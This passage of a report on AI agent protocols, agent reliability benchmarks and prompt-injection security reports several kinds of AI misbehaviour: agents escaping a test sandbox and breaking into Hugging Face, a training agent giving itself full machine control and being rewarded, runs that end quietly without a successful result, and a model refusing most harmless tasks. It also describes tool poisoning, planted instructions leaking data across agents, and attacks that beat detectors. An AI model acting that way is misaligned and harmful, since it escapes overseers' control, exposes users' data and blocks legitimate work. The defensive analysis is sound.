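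A valid signature is useful only if the client knows whose key made it. The signature can include a web address for the public key, so an attacker could write a card in the haulage company's name, sign it with the attacker's own key and link to the matching public key. That signature would be valid, so the client has to confirm separately that the key belongs to the haulage company, for instance by checking it against a stored list of trusted keys.

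With that check, a signature proves that someone holding the company's key issued the card and that nobody has altered it since. It does not prove that the agent is competent or honest, since a company with no lorries can still sign a card that advertises same-day delivery. The signature also doesn't cover the model behind the address, and the company can replace that model without changing the card. A correctly signed description can still contain hostile instructions, an attack that a later section covers.

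The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) describes signed cards as "cryptographic identity verification". Ghumare more accurately says that signing protects the card's integrity but doesn't establish identity. Signing is also optional, and the specification only recommends that clients verify a signature before trusting a card.

### Using A2A and MCP together

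While it arranges the booking, the haulage agent can use MCP for its own tools, such as a route planner and a database of drivers:

```
repair firm's agent ── MCP ──> stock database
        │
       A2A
        │
haulage agent ── MCP ──> route planner, driver database
```

A worked example by Elastic, a search-software company, follows the same pattern. In it, a newsroom of specialised agents coordinates through A2A and accesses tools through MCP servers.

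Google donated A2A to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, and IBM merged its Agent Communication Protocol into A2A that August. On 17 August 2026, A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which already hosted MCP. The two protocols remain separate standards.

### Declared support and actual use

In April 2026 the Linux Foundation counted more than 150 organisations that support A2A. A week later, Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026) gave a figure of over 100 technology companies. Neither announcement defines support, so the figures are weak evidence of use. Cloud services from Google, Microsoft and Amazon can host or connect A2A agents, which makes the protocol easier to adopt but doesn't show how many customers use it.

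There is less evidence of production use. The Linux Foundation mentions deployments in supply chains, finance, insurance and IT operations without naming a company that runs one. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) reports that Huawei has made A2A the standard link between Celia, its operating system's assistant, and agents inside apps, so Celia can, for example, hand a long task to an app's agent. It also reports that Tencent's WeChat is among the first large apps to connect to phone makers' assistants this way, which lets users start messages and calls through them. These are substantial cases, but they come from A2A's own backers, and the announcement doesn't include the number of tasks or how many succeeded.

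### Is a separate protocol necessary?

The haulage company could instead run an MCP server with a tool called `book_transport`. The repair firm's agent already has an MCP client, and the company could put its whole agent behind that one tool. Both protocols have to handle discovery, logins, inputs and results, so supporting a second one means more code to write and secure. MCP's newer features strengthen this argument, because a tool can now run for hours and request information partway through:

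| | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the service | Tool name, text and input schema | Agent Card with skills |
| Request | Arguments that fit the schema | Message with text, files or data |
| Long work | Optional Tasks extension | Tasks in the core standard |
| Questions during the work | Yes | Yes |
| Refusal | Error message from the tool | `REJECTED` state |
| List of a client's tasks | Removed in the current version | Yes |

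Some systems need neither protocol for delegation. According to *A2A vs MCP*, agents within one codebase can call each other as functions, while A2A can be useful when different teams or vendors own the agents.

A2A gives every company the same way to decline work, request approval and keep related tasks together. Developers could build all of this on top of MCP, but each haulage company might do it differently, and the repair firm would again need an adapter for each one. The A2A Project's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol*, the introduction to its code, gives a different reason for the protocol, which is that agents should work together "as agents, not just as tools". That reason is weaker on its own, since a tool can accept free text and have an agent behind it.

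If the repair firm always uses one haulage company and fills in the same five fields, a tool is simpler than A2A. A2A becomes more useful when the firm deals with many companies whose agents negotiate or need approval. It standardises the exchange but not the content of the booking. One company's artifact may list the delivery time under `delivery` and another's under `eta`, so the repair firm's agent has to work out that they mean the same thing.

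## How reliably agents complete digital tasks

To get the bearing to the factory, the repair firm's agent has to identify the part, find it in the stock database, request the right delivery and check the booking against the deadline. A mistake in any one of these steps can leave the customer without a bearing on Wednesday.

### How errors add up

Suppose a task has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and a failure at one step has no effect on the others. The whole task then succeeds with probability

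P(success) = pⁿ

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes about 61% of 50-step tasks. To complete 90% of them, it could make only one error in about 475 steps.

Ai2 (2026), a research institute, reports a steep drop of this kind in the first results from AstaBench, its set of tests of scientific work. In the hardest part, agents had to turn a research idea into working code and a written report. Ai2's best agent often completed 60 to 70% of the required steps but finished only 3% of the tasks perfectly. An agent with a 70% chance of completing each of ten independent steps would complete all ten 2.8% of the time, though real tasks rarely fit the formula so neatly.

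The formula underestimates success when an agent notices and repairs its errors. If the agent in the first example fixes four errors out of five, only 0.2% of its steps fail permanently, and it completes 90% of its tasks. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Tool Decathlon*, tested models on tasks across 32 applications and found no significant correlation between a model's success rate and how often its tool calls raised errors. They suggest that error messages can help a model work out how a tool behaves. Most models still did worse in runs that contained errors. Longer tasks were not always harder. When the researchers sorted the tasks into three groups by average number of turns, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 did better on the longest group than on the middle one.

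The formula is too optimistic when a single cause makes many steps less reliable than they were in short tests. For example, every tool result lengthens the context, and *MCP-Universe* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2025) found that this often led to overflow and worse performance on tasks with many steps. If all 50 steps of a task succeed 99% of the time, the task succeeds 61% of the time, but if the rate for the last 25 steps drops to 97%, the task succeeds only 36% of the time. A shared cause can also keep the agent from correcting a mistake. If the agent copies the wrong part number from the customer's email, the stock search, the booking and the final check will all use that number, so they will match and no error message will appear.

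### Success once and success every time

The repair firm can't tell from a single success rate whether its agent fails at random or always fails at the same jobs. Two measures help distinguish these cases. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents, with a language model playing the customer. It introduced pass^k, the probability that an agent completes the same task in all k attempts. GPT-4o, then a leading model, completed fewer than half of the tasks, and its pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) considers τ-bench well suited to reliability research because its long conversations let researchers measure both consistency and how errors build up.

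Researchers estimate both measures from n trials, of which c succeed:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Suppose the agent books the lorry correctly in 6 of 8 trials. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight trials, and 15 of them contain only successes, so pass^4 is 15/70, or about 0.21. Pass@4 is 1, because with only two failures, any four trials must include a success. That value is only an estimate, since an agent with a true success rate of 75% would still fail all four attempts about once in 256 sets. Raising 6/8 to the fourth power would give 0.32 for pass^4, but that method overestimates on average, because lucky samples raise the result by more than unlucky ones lower it.

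A high pass@k is useful only if someone can tell which attempt worked and the failed attempts do no harm. A programmer can test four versions of a program and keep the one that passes, but an agent that makes four attempts to book one lorry could send three unwanted ones to the warehouse.

*MCPMark* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) ran each task four times and reset the software after every run. GPT-5 succeeded in 52.6% of runs (pass@1). It solved 68.5% of tasks at least once (pass@4) and 33.9% all four times (pass^4). If it had had the same 52.6% chance in every run of every task, pass@4 would have been about 95% and pass^4 about 8%, so its chance of success varied between tasks. It failed all four runs on about a third of the tasks and had mixed results on another third, where more attempts would mainly have helped.

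### Benchmarks with real MCP servers

MCP-Universe, MCPMark, Toolathlon (the short name of *The Tool Decathlon*) and MCP-Atlas all connect models to working MCP servers, but they measure success differently. In MCP-Universe, programs check the format and content of the result, and some fetch live data, such as current ticket prices, to get the correct answer. MCPMark and Toolathlon use scripts to check the state of the software after the agent has finished, for instance whether the right grades are in a course database.

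*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) scores the agent's final answer. Each task has a list of facts that a correct answer should contain, and a language model gives the answer one point, half a point or nothing for each fact. An answer passes if it averages at least 0.75. If a stock query had four such facts, an answer with the right shelf, bin and quantity but the wrong warehouse would pass.

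| Benchmark | Tasks | MCP servers | What is checked | Best score in the original paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Universe | 231 | 11 | Result, sometimes against live data | GPT-5, 43.7% |
| MCPMark | 127 | 5 | Final state of the software | GPT-5, 52.6% |
| Toolathlon | 108 | 32 | Final state of the software | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 38.6% |
| MCP-Atlas | 1,000 | 36 | Facts in the final answer | Muse Spark, 82.2% |

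The first three scores date from August to October 2025 and are out of date. MCP-Atlas gives a better idea of how current models perform. In October 2026, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 led the ranking kept by Scale AI, the company that developed the benchmark, with 88.1%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 at 87.2% and Claude Opus 5 at 85.8%. The order of these three means little because each score has a margin of error of about two points, and Bandi and colleagues found that changing the judging model could move a score by two to five points.

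Part of the rise in MCP-Atlas scores comes from a change in the testing method. In April 2026 Scale AI upgraded the judging model, added retries for temporary tool errors and replaced a limit of 20 turns with a limit of 100 tool calls. Claude Opus 4.5, which had led an earlier version of the ranking with 62.3%, scored 69.8% under the new rules. Opus 5 then reached 85.8% under the same rules, cutting the failure rate by more than half, so most of the rise comes from better models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best model in the original Toolathlon tests, scores only 59.5% on MCP-Atlas, so today's leading models would very probably beat its Toolathlon result too.

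The choice of tasks and servers also affects the scores. Luo and colleagues deliberately made MCP-Universe hard by discarding any task that models could easily do without the servers or could consistently solve within five tries. Li and colleagues repaired or rewrote many of the servers they used because the open-source versions had bugs or lacked necessary tools. A firm that installs an open-source server without repairing it may get worse results. In MCPMark, GPT-5 completed 76% of the tasks in a local PostgreSQL database but only 42% of those in Notion, an online workspace. Wu and colleagues attribute such gaps to training data, which developers can collect more easily for local software.

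Agents' scores in Scale AI's other rankings vary widely with the type of work. Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4% on one set of software engineering tasks, but the best score on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of economically valuable remote work, is 21.25%, by Claude Opus 5.5. The repair firm can therefore infer little from an 88% score on MCP-Atlas about how often an agent could run a whole repair job.

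### Where the failures occur

Bandi and colleagues had a language model diagnose about 6,900 failures by 20 models and assign each one a main cause. The examples below apply their categories to the repair firm:

| Failure | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped too early | Finds the bearing but never books the lorry | 18.7% |
| Misunderstood the task | Looks for the customer's stock instead of the firm's | 15.1% |
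| Combined results wrongly | Pairs one bearing's shelf with another's quantity | 12.0% |
| Used no tool | Answers from memory | 10.5% |
| Did not recover from an error | Repeats the same rejected call | 10.3% |
| Wrong tool | Searches the supplier's catalogue | 9.0% |
| Wrong argument | Leaves the suffix off the part number | 6.9% |
| Misread a result | Takes the bin number for the quantity | 7.6% |
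| Invented a fact | Gives a delivery time that no tool returned | 4.1% |
| Reasoned wrongly | Decides that Thursday meets a Wednesday deadline | 4.1% |
| Broke a condition | Books a lorry above the price limit | 1.7% |

Wrong tools and wrong arguments, which a developer might suspect first, account for only 16% of failures. A stricter input schema would therefore not prevent most failures. The figure is approximate because the model that diagnosed the failures had to pick one cause even when several contributed.

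One MCP-Atlas task requires an agent to find the abstract of a paper on advertising and details of the user's most successful advertising campaign. GLM-4.5 found the paper but searched for the campaign in a store of notes about a construction company, although the data were in Notion. It then reported that it had found no campaign data. It failed the task, but this was much safer than inventing a campaign because the user knew what was missing.

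Newer models fail in different ways. Early stopping caused 41.4% of GPT-5.4's failures but only 3.6% of GPT-5.5's, while the share caused by combining results incorrectly rose from 11.2% to 19.8%. Because a fall in one category's share automatically raises the others, we can compare the models better by multiplying each share by the model's overall failure rate. By this measure, early stopping fell from about 12% of all tasks to 1%, and incorrectly combined results rose from about 3% to 5%. GPT-5.5 seems to carry on with many tasks that GPT-5.4 would have left unfinished, but it gets some of them wrong at the end. Users may find a complete but incorrect answer harder to spot than one with an obvious gap.

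Agents also struggle with long tool outputs. In Toolathlon, between 15 and 35% of each model's runs included an output too long to handle normally, such as the full contents of a database, and most models succeeded less often in those runs. The tasks were often simple, such as comparing prices.

False reports of success are harder to count. Wu and colleagues separate runs that broke down visibly, for example by reaching the turn limit, from runs that ended normally but failed the script's check. The second kind made up more than half of the failures for every model they discuss, and over 80% for GPT-5 at high reasoning effort. A run can end this way without the agent claiming success. Still, a user who sees only that the agent has finished gets no warning that the task failed, so the repair firm should check the booking in the haulage company's records rather than rely on the agent's summary.

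### Paying twice

Some failures happen because the agent doesn't know that an action worked. Suppose the agent pays the haulage company £180 through a payment tool, but the connection drops before the reply arrives. The agent can't distinguish this from a request that never reached the server. If it tries again, it may pay twice, but if it gives up and the request was lost, the company won't be paid.

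Even small error rates matter for payments. If a firm makes 10,000 payments a month and one reply in a thousand goes missing, an agent that always retries will make about ten duplicate payments a month. MCP clients have to resend a call after a broken connection, and A2A does not oblige remote agents to detect repeated messages, so the payment service itself has to prevent duplicates.

An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a delivery time to 09:30 is idempotent, but paying £180 is not. A service can make a payment safe to repeat by accepting an idempotency key, a unique label for one intended action:

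```json
{
  "name": "pay_invoice",
  "arguments": {
    "invoice": "HB-5521",
    "amount": "180.00",
    "currency": "GBP",
    "idempotency_key": "job-731-transport-1"
  }
}
```

The agent's software creates the key and saves it before sending the request. When the payment service receives a new key, it makes the payment and stores the key with the result. If the reply gets lost, the software sends the same request with the same key. The service finds the key in its records and returns the stored result without paying again.

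For this to work, the service must save the key and the payment together, because a crash between the two could leave a payment with no record of its key. It must also handle two copies of a request that arrive at the same moment, usually by having the database accept each key only once. If a known key arrives with a different amount, the service should reject the request. It also needs to keep keys for longer than any agent might keep retrying.

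Ordinary software can store a key and reuse it exactly, but a model that writes its own keys might produce a new one for each attempt, which removes the protection against duplicate payments. The harness should therefore create the key, preferably from something permanent such as the job number, so that an agent that restarts after a crash gets the same key. A second payment that the firm intends to make needs a new key.

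If a service doesn't support keys, the agent can first ask for all payments against invoice HB-5521 and pay only if there are none. If the first payment is still in progress at that point, the list may come back empty and the agent may pay the invoice twice. Waiting before the check makes this less likely but does not rule it out. When the status remains unclear and the sum is large, the agent should report that it doesn't know whether the payment went through and leave the decision to a person.

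A benchmark's scoring method determines whether it can detect duplicate payments. Yao and colleagues compare the database at the end of the conversation with the intended state, so a second payment recorded there would count as a failure. MCP-Atlas scores only the final answer, so an agent that paid twice could still pass by giving the right booking reference.

### Whether more agents help

A firm could divide the job among three agents, so that one finds the bearing, another books transport and a third writes to the customer. Each agent has less to read and fewer tools to choose from, but every handover can introduce an error. The first agent might pass on the part number without the deadline, and the second would then book a cheaper lorry for Thursday. If each agent does its part correctly 90% of the time and nobody checks the result, the whole job succeeds only 73% of the time. Two agents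 might also pay the same invoice, which an idempotency key prevents only if both agents take it from the same job record.

Extra agents can also repeat the same work and vote on the answer. If three agents are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. But three copies of one model may all misread an unclear part number in the same way. If they always make the same errors, the vote is no more accurate than a single agent's answer.

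Measured gains from adding agents are modest. In OpenAI's own results on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8% alone and 91.9% with subagents, so it failed about 28% less often (R&D World, 2026). That is a useful improvement, but command-line tasks give agents plenty of feedback from programs and tests, and bookings or payments may give them less. The surrounding software also affects scores. The same page shows that GPT-5.5 scored 88.0% in OpenAI's report but about 81% with the simpler harness Anthropic used, a difference more than twice as large as the gain from subagents.

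Agents that use specialised subagents still struggle with long tasks. Ai2's Asta v0, which routes work to subagents, had the best overall score in the first AstaBench results, at about 53%, but no Ai2 agent scored above 3% on completing the hardest tasks from start to finish. More elaborate software does not always help either. Luo and colleagues found that Cursor, a commercial coding agent, did no better on MCP-Universe than a standard loop of reasoning and tool calls.

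Some designs have one agent act and use the others to support it. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) analysed common errors on τ-bench and proposed IRMA, a group of agents that rework the input to make the acting agent more reliable. The repair firm could add an agent that only checks bookings. That agent would have to read the customer's original email and the haulage company's record to catch a wrong part number or a missing deadline, because a summary from the first agent could repeat its mistake.

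## Hostile instructions in tools and data

The failures described so far were accidents, but an outsider can also cause failures deliberately through prompt injection, which means planting text that the agent's model treats as an instruction from its user. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls prompt injection indirect when the text arrives in outside content, such as an email or a web page.

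The attack works because the user's request, the tool descriptions and the results of earlier calls all reach the model as one stream of text. The host marks where each piece came from, and training teaches the model to give these markers weight, but nothing forces it to. Databases once had a similar flaw: text typed into a web form could run as a command. Programmers fixed it by sending the command and the text separately, so that the database never interprets the text as a command. A language model has no separate input for text that it should read but never follow.

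Ignoring all instructions in outside text would not work either, because many of them are useful. A supplier's website may tell customers to log in before ordering, or to order an old part under a new number. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that an instruction in a website's own menus is generally more reliable than the same instruction in a user review.

### How hostile text and code get in

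A customer can put hostile instructions in an email, and a supplier can put them in the notes field of a stock record. The stock server returns the note correctly, and the note passes every schema check because it is valid text. Hostile text can also reach a model through a camera, which a later section on robots covers.

In tool poisoning, the hostile text is in a tool's description. The host loads descriptions before the agent starts work, so a poisoned tool can do harm without running. For example, a currency converter's description could contain a false rule about how to use another server's email tool.

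A server can also provide an honest tool description while the firm reviews it, then change it a month later. MCP clients fetch the list of tools again when their copy expires, so the new text can reach the model without a new installation. Most malicious servers may be malicious from the start. Ox Security, which sells security software, examined suspicious software components between July and October 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*, it found prompt injection or tool poisoning in 22% of the MCP servers it flagged, and 82% were already malicious in the first version it saw.

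#### Trusted servers with too much authority

A server can do harm without containing anything hostile. Suppose the stock server logs in to the database with an account that can read everything, and an employee who may see only stock levels asks for customers' addresses. If the server checks its own permissions but not the employee's, it returns the addresses. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its greater authority on behalf of a caller who lacks it. Model Context Protocol's *security considerations* warns of this problem in servers that act as intermediaries to other companies' services. Kale (2026) argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that the July revision of MCP leaves more of the enforcement to each server's developers.

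Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases had a related flaw. An attacker could use the software to reach services closed to outsiders, because it could follow a redirect to an address inside a company's network without properly checking the destination. The Russian-language news report *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 8 out of 10, and that of a milder flaw in a tool from the security company Rapid7 at 2.7. Both companies have fixed their software. Syed Anas Mohiuddin, the independent researcher who demonstrated the attacks, says that JPMorgan, Weaviate (a database company) and a French government agency fixed the same flaw in their own MCP servers, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*.

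#### Malicious and abandoned packages

Many MCP servers are packages that developers download from public registries, and each one depends on dozens of others. In June 2026 a variant of the Shai-Hulud worm, a program that spreads through such packages, hit MCP-themed packages on PyPI, the main registry for Python. It targeted the keys of AI coding assistants, according to Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026). Such an attack needs no prompt injection, because the hostile code runs directly with the user's permissions.

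Abandoned packages are a risk even when their developers were honest. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026) reports that Glow Labs found coding agents installing servers that were no longer maintained. In 98% of the sessions where this happened, the agent appeared to have taken the package's name from its training data. Glow Labs found four serious flaws in the abandoned servers. The worst, in a server that controls a web browser, lets a prompt injection make the agent start any program on the machine. The maintainers archived that server in May 2025 and will not fix it. Nobody has yet reported an attack that uses the flaw, but developers and automated systems have downloaded the abandoned packages more than 17.3 million times since July 2025.

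#### False claims by A2A agents

A correctly signed Agent Card can still contain false claims or hostile instructions (see the section on A2A). The instructions can take effect because the card's descriptions and example requests enter the client's context. Ghumare advises developers to treat every card as untrusted input.

### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

An agent can leak data when it has access to private information, reads untrusted content and can send data out. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta".

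Suppose the repair firm's stock database also contains the prices it has negotiated with each customer. A stranger emails a question about a bearing and hides a request for the price list in the message. The agent reads the email as part of its job, queries the database with its own valid login and replies with the prices. The firm allows each of these actions, and the OAuth checks described earlier pass because the agent is acting for an authorised employee.

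Removing any one of the three capabilities prevents the theft. If the agent that reads strangers' emails can query only stock levels, it has no prices to leak. If the agent with access to the prices reads only text written by the firm, the stranger's request never reaches it. Stopping an agent from sending data out is harder, because almost any outgoing call can carry data. The agent could put a price in a search sent to a supplier's server, in a web address or in the text of an A2A booking. Some attacks, such as reserving every bearing in the warehouse, don't require sending data out.

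Splitting work between agents helps only if hostile text does not pass between them. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three GPT-5.2 agents, in which one read a database of job applicants, one sent messages and one coordinated the other two. The user asked the system to send a summary to a colleague on Slack, a workplace chat service. An instruction planted in the database reached the messaging agent inside the summary, and that agent also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

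### Measured attack rates

Published success rates for these attacks run from 0 to 99%, mainly because researchers test different attacks and count success differently.

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) measured tool poisoning with 1,348 test cases, built on 353 tools from 45 real MCP servers. Each case added a tool with malicious instructions in its description to a server's legitimate tools, then gave the agent a harmless request. An attack succeeded if the agent used a legitimate tool to carry out the malicious instructions. Across 20 model settings, the average success rate was 36.5%, and the highest was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. Attacks that changed an argument, such as the recipient of an email, succeeded most often, at 46.7%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but in fewer than 3% of cases. More reasoning did not protect the models. Attacks on Qwen3-8B succeeded 14.0%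 of the time with its reasoning mode off and 41.8% with it on. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

The largest test of hostile text in returned data is a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, a participant had to make the agent take a harmful action and keep any sign of it out of the final reply. The success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Unlike most real attackers, the participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. They could also try repeatedly, as real attackers can, and eventually succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and against Gemini 2.5 Pro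 in all 37.

Newer models resist familiar attacks well. They do worse when the attacker wants something close to what the user asked for, such as a changed delivery time instead of a stolen price list. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) compares the two on AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated tool tasks. The table shows how often an attack succeeded within three attempts, counting only cases in which the agent reached the planted text:

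| Model | Fixed goal | Goal near the task, wrong result | Goal near the task, harmful result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.5% | 7.5% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.5% | 10.9% | 4.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.5% | 16.4% | 8.3% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 1.6% | 21.5% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.3% | 32.4% | 5.7% |

On the first column alone, a buyer would think the five models about equally safe.

Attackers who adapt succeed even more often. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had 16 AI agents search together for text that would work, with up to 320 attempts per scenario. The goal was always a harmless tool call unrelated to the user's task, so a model could not pass just by recognising something dangerous. When Gemini 4 Argon was the attacker, Gemini 4 Argon as defender resisted every attempt in 66 of 100 scenarios, Gemini 3.8 Flash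 in 10, and three leading open-weight models (Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) in one each. The strength of the attacker mattered a great deal. Within the first 150 attempts, Gemini 3.6 Flash as attacker never succeeded against Argon, while Argon as attacker succeeded against Argon in 13 scenarios. Kurakin and colleagues had switched off Google's additional defences outside the model, so these rates do not describe Google's finished products.

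Attacks also disrupt the user's own task. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of many models, attackers compromised 19.6% of runs on average. GPT-4o-mini's task completion rate fell from 77.5% without an attack to 62.6% with one.

### Training models to rank instructions

Developers can train a model to prioritize the user's instructions over text from tools. They create examples in which a document contains a planted instruction, then train the model to prefer an answer that completes the user's task over one that follows the planted instruction. Meta trained Meta-SecAlign this way, starting from an ordinary Llama model.

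The training works against attacks similar to those it used. In *On Task, Off Track*, attacks with a fixed goal succeeded against Meta-SecAlign 1.6% of the time, compared with 21.5% when the attacker wanted a wrong result close to the user's task. Gemini 3.6 Flash resisted the attacks in one of Kurakin and colleagues' scenarios and Argon resisted them in 66, which suggests that models can become much more robust. This comparison does not separate the effect of the training from that of greater general ability.

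Training adds no steps while the agent works, but it can make a model too cautious. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks adapted from AgentDojo. They suspect the model associated the test environment with attacks, in which case it might refuse less in ordinary use.

It takes less work to leave the model unchanged and alter its prompt, by marking untrusted text or by repeating the user's request after it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, while attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 95% of the time. A test with fixed attacks is therefore a poor guide to how a defence will do once attackers know about it. Google's researchers make the same point in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025).

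### Detectors and filters

A detector is a second model that reads each tool result before the agent does and blocks or removes suspicious text. To be useful, it has to distinguish hostile instructions from helpful ones. Li and colleagues tested this with 60 tasks and 560 attack cases in which the agent always needed to follow at least one helpful instruction from outside. An agent running on GPT-4o completed almost no tasks with two of the detectors, ProtectAI and PIGuard, because they also blocked the helpful instructions. A third, PromptGuard2, let too many attacks through.

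An attacker can also keep rewriting a message until the detector accepts it. According to Kurakin and colleagues, adaptive attacks in 2025 beat twelve well-known defences of various kinds, raising their success rates from nearly 0% to over 90%. Defences in commercial products may hold up better. When the team attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash with Google's outside defences switched on, it succeeded in 6 of 80 AgentDojo cases. But it made at most 25 attempts per case and used a weaker attacking model.

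Checking an agent's outgoing messages is more dependable when software can recognise the secret. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 attacks by an adaptive attacker on nine defence set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. When ordinary program code checked each reply before delivery, nothing leaked in 15,000 attacks. The repair firm could use such a filter to stop any message that contains a password. Negotiated prices are harder to filter because honest quotations also contain prices. A filter on replies also would not stop the agent from making a false reservation.

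### Pinned and signed tools

When the firm approves a tool, the host can store a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the text of the tool's description. If the description later changes, the fingerprint no longer matches and the host blocks the tool until someone reviews it. A signature adds evidence of who published the description, as with signed Agent Cards.

Pinning a tool's description prevents silent changes to it, but preserves any hostile text the reviewer missed. Pinning protects less against remote servers, whose owners can change the code without changing the description. Ox Security found that 67% of MCP servers ran on the publisher's own infrastructure, where nobody else can check which code is running.

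On the firm's own machines, pinning has to cover every package that a server depends on. James Lagermann of the security company Corelight found a server that was supposedly pinned to one release but had run with 15 different sets of packages in five weeks. The program that launched it kept fetching newer versions of its dependencies, and 23 of the 69 had changed. Corelight then froze five servers by recording the exact version and fingerprint of every package and installing each server once. Help Net Security reports that the servers started 457 times over the next two weeks without any package changing.

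Freezing does not reduce the number of tasks an agent can complete, but it creates maintenance work. When Corelight froze one server, 40 of its packages were already out of date, including some that affected security. The firm needs someone to watch for fixes and install them. It also remains exposed if an attacker gets hostile code into a release before the firm freezes that release.

### Separating the plan from the data

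CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, does not depend on a model recognising hostile text. It divides the agent between two models and an interpreter, a program that carries out the plan. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains the steps. The planning model reads the user's request and writes a short program before it has seen any outside data. If an employee asks the agent to find out which part the latest email is about and send the stock level to the service desk, the program might look like this:

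```python
email = read_latest_email()
part = reader("Which part number does this email mention?", email)
stock = search_stock(part_number=part)
send_email(to="service@repair.example", body=stock)
```

The interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. On the second line, it gives the email to the other model, called `reader` here, which has no tools and can only return a value. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with the people who may read it. Before every tool call, a policy checks these labels and allows or denies the call. A hostile email can still make `reader` return the wrong part number, but it cannot add another `send_email` line, because the planning model never reads the email.

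CaMeL offers no such protection against tool poisoning. The planning model has to read the tool descriptions to write the program, and CaMeL treats them as trusted. The firm therefore still has to review and pin its tools.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested the design on a version of AgentDojo with several cooperating agents, using five models and 949 attacked runs for each model and set-up. On average, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of runs without CaMeL and 0.2% when each agent used it. Without CaMeL, the success rate ranged from 36.1% for GPT-4.1 to 0% for GPT-5.5, so the newest models had little to gain from it on this test. The attacks did not adapt, and a stronger attacker might have succeeded against GPT-5.5.

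CaMeL sharply lowered the success rate on 112 industrial tasks from another benchmark, by 21.6 percentage points on average and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. One reason is that the planning model must write the whole program before it sees any results. If the agent finds on the supplier's website halfway through the task that the bearing has a new part number, the program may contain no step for that case. Li and colleagues found that performance fell severely on tasks that require such changes of plan. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require them, so good results on that benchmark can hide the problem.

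Rewording a hostile message does not help an attacker add steps to a CaMeL program, because the interpreter enforces the separation regardless of wording. But an attacker can influence which of the program's existing steps run. If the program orders a new bearing whenever stock is low, a falsely low stock figure triggers an order. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this branch steering and describes it as a critical remaining weakness.

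The protection can also fail between agents. In the leak of job applicants' details, all three agents used CaMeL. The coordinating agent never showed the planted text to its own planning model, but it included the text in its request to the messaging agent, whose planning model treated the request as a trusted instruction. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and outside data through separate channels and having the interpreter enforce the split. After this change, no attack in their test succeeded, but the share of tasks completed fell by a further 3.2 percentage points on average.

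In their system, one developer controlled all the agents. An A2A message can also carry text and data in separate parts, but the haulage company's agent would have to keep the data away from its planning model, and the repair firm cannot check whether it does.

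## Unauthorised actions and limits on permission

An agent can also do harm when nobody attacks it. It may misjudge what its user allowed, destroy something that stands in the way of its task, or get around a refusal. It may still complete the task. For example, the repair firm's agent could get the last bearing by cancelling another customer's reservation.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model could exploit software flaws. The test, called ExploitGym, ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct internet access. The agents escaped the sandbox and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on its production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

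OpenAI's technical report blames a combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, yet 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another came from this group. The agents communicated through a shared store of software packages.

Training had probably made the problem worse. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on a test website that offered no way to set it. The agent gave itself full control of the machine and changed the time, and the training process rewarded it. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common over one of the training runs behind the research model.

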